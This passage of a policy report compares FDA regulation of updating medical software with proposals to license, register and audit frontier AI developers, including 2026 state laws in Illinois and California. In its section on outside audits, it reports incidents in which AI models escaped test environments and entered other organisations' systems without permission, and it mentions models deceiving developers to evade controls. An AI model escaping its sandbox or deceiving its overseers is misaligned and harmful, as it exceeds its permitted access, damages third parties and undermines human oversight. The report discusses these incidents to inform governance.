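The FDA also struggled to compare the companies. It could only require them to provide data that the law already required, and although they volunteered a great deal more, they measured different things in different ways. The agency collected 250 indicators and measures from the companies, public comments and published research. It sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (when a company withdraws an update and restores the earlier version), but this didn't make the companies'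 figures comparable. If one company counts every complaint and another counts only those its engineers confirm, the company with the more thorough count will look worse.

The FDA caused some of this difficulty itself by beginning the appraisals without fixed criteria, because it did not want to restrict the design too early. The results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA recommended that any future programme define in advance what it would assess and use specially trained teams. The National Board already reviews repair companies in roughly this way.

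In the appraisals, the FDA learned more from data on how a company's processes performed over time than from its written procedures alone. An auditor who read only the procedures would not notice if a company followed all of them but still had to withdraw a third of its updates.

The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. It considered these checks especially valuable for high-risk and novel products. Even for low-risk software, it needed more work to identify products for which the appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought a thorough appraisal could shorten product reviews by letting reviewers concentrate on clinical data, cybersecurity and other product-specific matters.

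That conclusion makes sense because a company can have excellent engineers and still build a heartbeat app that works badly on some patients. Reviewers would find the problem by testing the app on those patients, but probably not by asking how the company manages its staff.

The pilot also assumed that companies with rigorous processes make safer software, but it had little chance of testing this. Viswanathan and colleagues had injury data for many workplaces, whereas the FDA had only nine volunteer companies and few products. The agency could therefore describe what well-regarded companies do, but could not show that patients using their software came to less harm.

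### The senators' objections

In October 2018, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith objected to the pilot in a letter quoted by MedTech Dive. They said it relied on design standards and data collected after release to shorten the review before release, or to "eliminate the need for premarket review all together". They asked which laws allowed this and whether the FDA would need new powers to precertify companies outside a pilot. An FDA spokesperson replied that the agency remained committed to oversight that ensures safe and effective products.

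In January 2019 the FDA published a legal framework that placed the pilot within the De Novo pathway (Mondaq, *FDA Issues a Regulatory Framework for Software Precertification*). Citeline's opinion article *Digital Health Precertification* argues that the agency did this in response to the senators and weakened the pilot as a result. The FDA replied to the senators' letter in June 2019, saying that precertification was critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field.

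The senators were not satisfied, and in October 2019 they sent 18 more questions, MedTech Dive reported. These covered the appraisals, the data from real use and now also the De Novo pathway. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published the letter and an FDA response in *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight* (2019).

One of the senators' complaints was that the FDA did not intend to collect the raw data behind the product performance analyses that participants had to share every quarter, according to Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*. A company that supplies only its own analysis can decide what counts as a malfunction. Makers also supply the test results in ordinary applications, but this weakness mattered more in Pre-Cert because the later data was supposed to make up for a lighter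 review at the start.

The senators' legal doubts proved correct, as the FDA acknowledged when it ended the pilot that it would need new legislation from Congress. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency of this early on and felt vindicated. The lack of legal authority does not by itself show that precertification was a bad idea. The FDA's finding about clinical performance and cybersecurity is stronger evidence against relying on precertification alone, because a new law would not have changed that finding.

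### Approving changes in advance

The FDA had meanwhile been developing a narrower solution for frequent updates. Under a predetermined change-control plan, the maker of a device lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

The FDA proposed these plans for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper. According to Healthcare Dive, AI devices on the market at the time were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, three months after Pre-Cert ended.

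The statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, covers all kinds of devices. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor product onto the market by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended.

Another rule deals with gradual drift. A company filing a 510(k) normally compares its device with an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its device with the version that the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, a competitor could use a version that no regulator had seen.

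The FDA finalised its advice for AI devices in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is the FDA's August 2025 edition of the same guidance. Both recommend a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the AI, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance.
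- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The test data must be separate from the training data, and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. This prevents a maker from passing its own test with an AI that has only learned the quirks of one hospital's scanner.

Plans are optional, as FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), but a maker that has one must follow it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order to stop its sale.

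The company still matters under this system. It must carry out its plan within its quality system, and the FDA must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the manufacturing does not meet the quality rules. The company also tests each update and decides whether it has passed. Unlike most boiler repairs, an AI update that follows the plan needs no outside approval. The FDA therefore trusts the company a good deal, but only with changes the agency has already considered.

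### A change inside the plan and one outside it

In June 2026 Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026) reported the clearance of MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0. The software outlines parts of the body on medical scans so that cancer specialists can plan radiation treatment that targets the tumour and spares healthy organs. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) presents the clearance as letting the AI change without the developer restarting the approval process, which is what a change-control plan allows.

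Suppose the plan lets GE HealthCare retrain the software on more scans to improve its outlines of organs that it already handles. Suppose it also sets a minimum overlap, for each organ, between the software's outlines and those drawn by specialists. The rules would then apply as follows:

| Change | Test result | What GE HealthCare must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the software on more scans | Every organ meets the minimum | Record the change and release it as the plan describes |
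| Retrain the software on more scans | The outline of one organ falls below the minimum | Hold the update back; releasing it would probably need a new submission |
| Add a function that recommends a radiation dose | The plan has no test for this | Probably make a new submission before release |

The first two rows involve the same planned change. The plan covers it only if the maker uses the agreed method and the result meets the agreed standard. The dose function falls outside the plan no matter how well it works, because the FDA never considered what could go wrong if software chose the dose.

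ASME's welding rules also separate changes that need a new test from changes that don't. ASME's committee decides which are which for everybody, whereas each device maker proposes its own list and the FDA accepts or rejects it.

### What a plan needs in order to work

A change-control plan requires the device to have a defined intended use. Without one, nobody could tell whether an update improves the existing product or turns it into a different one. Outlining organs for radiation treatment is a specific enough use.

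The plan also depends on the maker being able to measure whether an update is good enough, and choosing the measure takes care. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a patient monitor that the maker retrains to reduce false alarms. The easiest way to do that is to make the monitor less sensitive, which could also make it miss more real emergencies. A maker that measured only false alarms could therefore follow its plan exactly and make the monitor more dangerous, so the plan must also include a test of how many real emergencies the monitor misses.

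Both assumptions are harder to meet with generative AI, which may answer the same question differently each time. The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

A device maker normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the device should do. The FDA acknowledges that generative devices give varied outputs and may change continuously, but Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it does not discuss how to write such a specification for them. She thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of how to assess risk. She suggests that change-control plans could help with continuous changes, but notes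 that performance can also drift when the maker has made no distinct change. A plan that takes effect only when somebody decides to release an update would not catch this drift.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Pre-Cert was partly based on the same idea. Monitoring could include periodically repeating the original tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this, even though its earlier guidance on other devices allows accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring.

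Another difficulty is that the company selling the device may not control the AI inside it. Many generative devices will probably run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. According to Covington, the FDA's position is that evaluating the foundation model is not enough and the device maker must evaluate the finished device. The agency has asked how device makers could detect and respond to updates by the model developer, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could cite with permission.

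When a supplier changes its AI model, a device maker can at least retest its product for one medical purpose. The supplier would find it much harder to write a change-control plan, because its model has thousands of uses.

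## Proposals to license or regulate the AI developer instead of the model

The supplier of a general-purpose AI model can't list everything its customers will do with it, so a government that wants to regulate such models has to choose whether to regulate particular uses (such as screening job applicants), every model that crosses a technical threshold, or the company that builds the models. Policy writers call the last option entity-based regulation.

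In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the main law should apply to developers because of their size and cover their conduct as a whole. They would keep some rules on models and uses.

### Where rules on uses and models misfire

One example of a law on uses is Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. The bill defined decisions about access so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules like this also come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive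 people, its users can't easily detect or fix the fault.

California's Senate Bill 1047, vetoed in September 2024, is an example of a rule on models. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), using the amount of computation, or compute, as a stand-in for danger. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it computes for longer after the user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

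Even counting the operations is difficult. Legislators would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate training data, and whether a failed run counts twice if the developer restarts it. If a model goes on learning after release, they would have to decide when training ends. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its compute accounting to stay just under the threshold.

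A law that instead applied to any model with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, because finding one would bring the developer under the law.

Some dangers also come from how a developer behaves or how it combines its models, and a law that assessed each model separately could miss them. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or quietly abolish the internal controls meant to prevent the theft. It might also create a new risk by using a highly capable model together with a weaker one that contains secret information about biological weapons that the first model lacks.

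### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that regulation cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems. A spending threshold, like a technical one, is a proxy for danger, but they expect it to go out of date more slowly, and legislators who know little about AI can understand it.

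Supporters of regulating the developer compare AI with banking and medicines. Regulators approve individual drugs because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. In banking, they supervise the bank itself, since a failure inside it can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. An AI developer resembles a bank because it keeps running and changing its models after customers start to use them.

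The paper does not endorse a particular set of duties, partly because its two authors may disagree about them. The lightest version would require a developer to disclose how it trains and tests models, uses them internally and guards against disloyal staff. A stricter law could require written risk procedures, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The most demanding form of entity-based regulation could subject developers to operating licences and continuous inspections like those for nuclear plants.

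Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models. It would also report major decisions between those reports if they were likely to increase capability or risk substantially. A law that required a report on each new model would have to define "new", which is hard because developers often build models by adjusting or combining old ones. The proposal avoids that problem, but somebody would still have to decide which changes were major. ASME's committee makes that decision for welding procedures, whereas here the developer would probably make it first.

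A developer might try to avoid the law by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. They also think regulators would easily notice such a scheme because there are so few companies at the frontier.

### Licences proposed since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. In his written testimony he suggested licensing or registration for developing and releasing powerful models. The licence would therefore have applied to a project, from training to release, but Congress did not create the agency.

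*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published that July, discussed licences for releasing frontier models and for developing them. Toner and Fist quote its definition of these models as foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper influenced the debate, but no American law adopted its licences.

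The senators who led Altman's hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published their own framework in September 2023. Under it, an independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. Of the three proposals, this was most like an R certificate, because it made the licence depend on the company's quality system.

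The framework did not become law either, and the senators later proposed testing the model instead of licensing the company. Their 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before developers could put them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

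Toner and Fist held workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023, with technical help from OpenAI and Microsoft staff. Toner was then an unpaid member of OpenAI's board. She and Fist concluded that licences for training were hard to introduce at that point because good practice was immature, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy rules might drive developers to build systems the rules didn't cover. They preferred to start with a register of large models.

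*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a register that Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in July 2023. A developer would confidentially tell the government how it trained a model, what tests it ran and what risks it knew about. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard, but commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. The government could therefore stop commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. This would give the government one of the main powers of a licensing authority without first requiring it to decide which models are safe enough.

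### An export licence for two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the company turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying. The department lifted the order on 30 June (Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)).

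On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman, who had called for licensing three years earlier, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government agreed to a broad launch in July.

An executive order from earlier in June said it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government was nevertheless deciding which models companies could release, when, and to whom. The administration completed a voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. AI developers therefore had no published standard to follow when preparing a model, unlike boiler contractors, who can read the 27 headings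 that reviewers will check. Permission also applied only to individual releases, so a company that got one model approved had no assurance about the next.

### The 2026 blueprints

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, followed in August with ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. None of the four would make a company get a licence before it trained a frontier model:

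| Blueprint | Developers covered | Who checks them | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and spent $100 million on training in the past year | Federal examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited private verifiers | Emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| Anthropic | Build models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | An independent evaluator | Options include a ban on new releases until the company corrects a violation |
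| Google | Have developed a frontier model, at first defined by 10²⁶ operations | Private auditors who report to an industry-funded regulator | Not spelled out |
| OpenAI | Large developers and the most capable models, with no figures given | An outside auditor every year and a federal evaluation before release | None |

ARI and Anthropic would each regulate only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a financial test. This exempts small companies but keeps the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in SB 1047. A company that spent billions and found a way to train dangerous models with less compute would escape regulation. Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of ARI's, so this is less likely under its proposal. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

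ARI's plan is the most detailed about what developers would have to do. Each would publish a safety framework covering five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and AI that escapes control. For each area, the framework would explain the tests, which results require action, and when the developer must notify the government. The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could never allow the margin of safety to fall. Each developer would also have to name an officer responsible for its framework.

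Federal staff would test the models and inspect the company, as the Federal Reserve's permanent teams do at the largest banks. A test might show that a model had crossed a danger level while the company did nothing about it, and an inspection might show that the company had never run the test. ARI would let private verifiers help check whether a company follows its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was good enough. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

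Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers certify each year that they have followed their frameworks, publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Under one of several enforcement options it offers, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model posed a significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk, which would limit political interference but leave it unable to respond to a danger that its staff noticed and both the developer and its evaluator missed.

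Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulator under federal supervision. One of its models is FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Auditors would at first check only whether each company had followed its own framework. Their reports would be confidential, and the company could respond to problems before a report was finished. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing another proposal modelled on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

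OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a federal centre evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. The developer would still make the final decision, though it would have to publish the findings and its response. Public embarrassment might deter a careless release, but a company losing customers to a competitor could decide to accept the embarrassment.

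Bills in Congress have also mostly avoided licensing the developer. The FRONTIER Act, which a House committee received in July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would license outside verifiers but only register large developers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

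CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while bills that matched what developers were already doing became law.

### Permission to work

In Washington State, a contractor who patches an ordinary boiler without an R certificate breaks the law even if the patch is perfect. The contractor must first satisfy the National Board, and loses business while waiting. Under the AI blueprints, a developer can start work without permission, and the government must find a violation or a danger before it can intervene.

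OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model without penalty if the federal centre missed its evaluation deadline. A shortage of staff at the centre would therefore let models be released before their evaluation was finished, whereas a shortage at a licensing authority would delay their release.

Google's proposed regulator would be less of a licensing body than some of the organisations Google cites as precedents, such as state bar associations, which control who may practise. An AI company would become a member because it had already developed a frontier model. Anthropic's option of banning a company's new releases is closer to taking away an R certificate, since a violation involving one model could delay the release of all the company's later ones, though the company could still train them.

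Licensing before training would also raise a practical difficulty. A new AI developer could demonstrate its testing and security on a small model, much as a new boiler company can demonstrate its quality system on a mock-up, but the abilities that most worry regulators might appear only in a large model.

### Objections to licensing

Licences can protect established companies from new competitors. A high spending threshold answers much of this objection, because a start-up would fall well below $1 billion. Even if the paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be 1% of the threshold. Delay could cost far more, particularly for a company that had just crossed the threshold and was trying to catch up. Boiler rules don't exempt small companies, since a bad weld by a two-person shop can kill people. Exempting small AI developers makes sense only while dangerous models remain expensive to build.

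Established companies might also gain too much influence over the regulator, a risk that Toner and Fist raised in 2023. The regulator Google proposes would have both industry representatives and independent directors on its board. Boiler manufacturers helped to write ASME's first code, so involving industry need not ruin a standard. But ASME's committee also included an engineer from the insurance industry, which paid for damage from explosions, and Google does not propose a seat for anyone with a similar interest in preventing accidents. Under ARI's proposal, developers would give advice but the government would set the standards.

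The Center for American Progress warns that a president could abuse government control by delaying one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. ARI and Anthropic propose published criteria and quick access to a court, which would make this harder. These protections seem more important for a licence than for a duty to report, because an official who controls a licence can harm a company just by doing nothing.

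A more basic problem is what a licence would certify. In 2023 Toner and Fist found no agreed set of tests for dangerous abilities and thought it premature to write any into law. Google proposes auditing procedures until standards exist. Boiler reviewers also let a company rewrite its manual to match its practice, but the company must still meet the NBIC and the construction code. AI has no equivalent of these codes yet, so a developer could pass a procedural audit by weakening its framework. This is a realistic concern, since ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

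Ball and Ramakrishnan would start regulating before anyone has agreed on a standard, because they think the law's first purpose is to collect the evidence needed to write one. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure but a much weaker one for licensing, because an authority with no standard would have to approve everyone or rely on its own discretion, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

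Rules for large companies do not reach everyone who can build or modify a powerful model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can fine-tune it for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend much more on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

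Hadfield's register would reach some of these developers, because business customers would have to check that a model was registered. This would give a foreign company that wanted American customers a reason to comply. But a business can also download a model's weights and run them on its own computers, and Hadfield leaves open whether it should have to check the register first.

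## Outside audits of frontier developers in the United States

No federal law requires AI developers to let an outsider check their safety work. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California has decided to approve auditors but not to require developers to use them. A draft bill in Congress would license auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

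A recent kind of accident helps to compare these rules. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test hacking skills only on computers with no internet connection, and a model under test gets online anyway. Nobody is hurt, and the developer fixes the connection the same day. Whether any outsider finds out depends on the rules:

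| Rules | What an outsider must examine | Who approves the outsider | How often | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Nobody | Never | Not applicable |
| Illinois's Act | Whether the developer follows its framework and the Act's disclosure rules | Nobody | Every year from 2028 | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the attorney general may sue |
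| California's SB 813 | Nothing, unless a developer chooses to hire an assessor | A state agency | No set interval | Nothing automatic |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Whether the developer follows its framework, and whether its safeguards are good enough | A federal centre | Every six months | The developer must respond to recommended corrections |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Whether the developer's controls work | Not stated | Not stated | The company's board should see that problems are fixed |

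### Published promises in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that both make large developers publish and comply with a safety framework. They must also publish reports on their models and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents. Illinois copied most of these requirements, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

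Advocates also wanted the earlier California and New York laws to require outside audits, but the requirement did not survive in either, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Both states therefore rely mainly on what developers disclose about themselves.

In the example, anyone could read the promise about internet connections on the developer's website, but an official would need to hear from the company, an employee or a journalist to learn that the developer had broken it. California's law protects certain employees who speak up, while New York's has no such provision. The published promise is still useful because it gives the attorney general something definite to enforce. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, and New York raises the cap to $3 million for repeat violations.

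A bill in the New York State Senate would introduce outside verification of whether developers comply with their frameworks. Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verification would be feasible there.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Act's audit duty applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

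The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, report on new models, send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, and not mislead anyone about these risks. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior people responsibility for the framework and enough power to carry it out. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model, although DLA Piper's headline refers to "third-party audits of AI models". The audit is much closer to a review of a boiler company's quality system than to the inspection of a repair.

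Separate outsiders may test the models. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise the extent of their involvement in its report on each new model. But the Act sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that outside testers did very little.

An auditor who found the internet connection in the example would have to decide whether it was a "material deviation" from the Act's requirements. If so, the auditor must describe it in the report and explain how and why it happened. This decision would be much harder if the developer had promised only "appropriate precautions" during testing, since almost any arrangement could fit those words. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights, but for most of them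 the developer only has to describe its approach. A developer can therefore make its audits easier to pass by promising less. The auditor could still criticise a vague framework when assessing the developer's controls, but the Act does not oblige the developer to accept the criticism.

The audit matters more because the developer might not have to report the accident itself. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the controls could also count, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An outsider may therefore first learn of a harmless escape through the yearly audit.

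No state body approves the auditors. The Act requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. If a developer hired a plainly unqualified auditor, the attorney general could presumably argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires. But that argument would be made in court after the audit, whereas a boiler company cannot use an inspector who lacks a National Board commission.

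The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of bribery, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a different one next year. The Act does not define "financial interest", and the hope of being rehired probably would not count. It also does not limit how many years the same firm can audit the same developer. The Gujarat experiment suggests that letting companies hire their own auditors is a serious weakness and that random rechecks help, but Illinois does not provide for rechecks.

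The Act is stronger on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI did not draw extensively on non-public information, a common practice among independent auditors in older industries. Illinois gives auditors a right to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Model weights and descriptions of dangerous abilities need protecting, but an auditor who cannot copy a log will find it hard to prove later what it contained.

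#### Who reads the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

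DLA Piper points out that Illinois has no explicit right to see the full report. The Act does exempt full copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. Boiler regulation in Washington State is almost the reverse, because the state gets the contractor's quality manual and the signed checklist for each job, while the National Board's review findings are closed to the public. Illinois gives the public far more information than a boiler owner gets, but its regulator may know little more than the public does.

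A bad audit is not itself an offence, but an auditor's description of the internet connection could give the attorney general most of the evidence for a case that the company failed to follow the framework, which is an offence. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act does not expressly empower anyone to stop the company from training or releasing models because of an auditor's findings.

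The Act includes a registration requirement that resembles a licence. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency. The contents the Act lists for this statement are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which concerns safety. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

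Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, the same day as its requirement that developers have a framework. MultiState sees the delay as time to build auditing expertise. California already requires large developers to have frameworks, so the first auditors will have existing work to draw on. But they will have no earlier Illinois audit to compare their findings with, and no agreed method for deciding how serious a deviation is.

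### California approves the auditors

California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The bill began as a plan to certify AI models.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much legislators removed from the bill over successive versions. Under the original bill, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting their requirements. If a certified model injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

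That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, because the certificate would have helped them in court. It would also have given them a reason to choose a lenient certifier, since a developer could have paid for an easy review and then used the certificate to defend itself against people its model had harmed.

As of January 2026, the bill, which the policy group Fathom sponsored, would have created a state commission to designate IVOs, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A later version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defined an audit as an examination of an AI system or model. The enacted definition instead concerns the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. So the bill moved from certifying the product to auditing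 the organisation, and from a strong legal reward to a weak one.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a pared-down SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no commission, no certificate for models and no presumption of reasonable care, although GovBuddy's summary above the text still describes the abandoned commission. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending or removing one. Grounds for removal include misrepresentation in an audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

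An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free from that company's control. Illinois has roughly the same rules, but under the IVO scheme a state agency can also withdraw its approval from an IVO that breaks them.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues a developer that has been audited under one of the identified standards, the developer can cite the audit, and the court must treat it as relevant but not conclusive.

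Each IVO must report to the state every year, mostly on its own methods, governance and funding, and any changes since it applied. The report does not have to include what the IVO found at any developer. California could therefore know a good deal about the quality of its auditors without learning that a model had escaped from a test.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Like the National Board's directory of repair companies, a registry shows buyers who has met the entry requirements. The California agency must state on its website that publishing the criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. The National Board and ASME similarly disclaim endorsing the items made or repaired by the companies they certify.

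Demand for IVOs may come from outside California. Illinois will require audits without specifying who is qualified to do them, so a developer that wants to be able to defend its choice of auditor might look for one designated by California. But California has until 1 January 2028 to finish its criteria, the same day the Illinois requirement begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before any IVO exists.

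### A federal licence for the verifier

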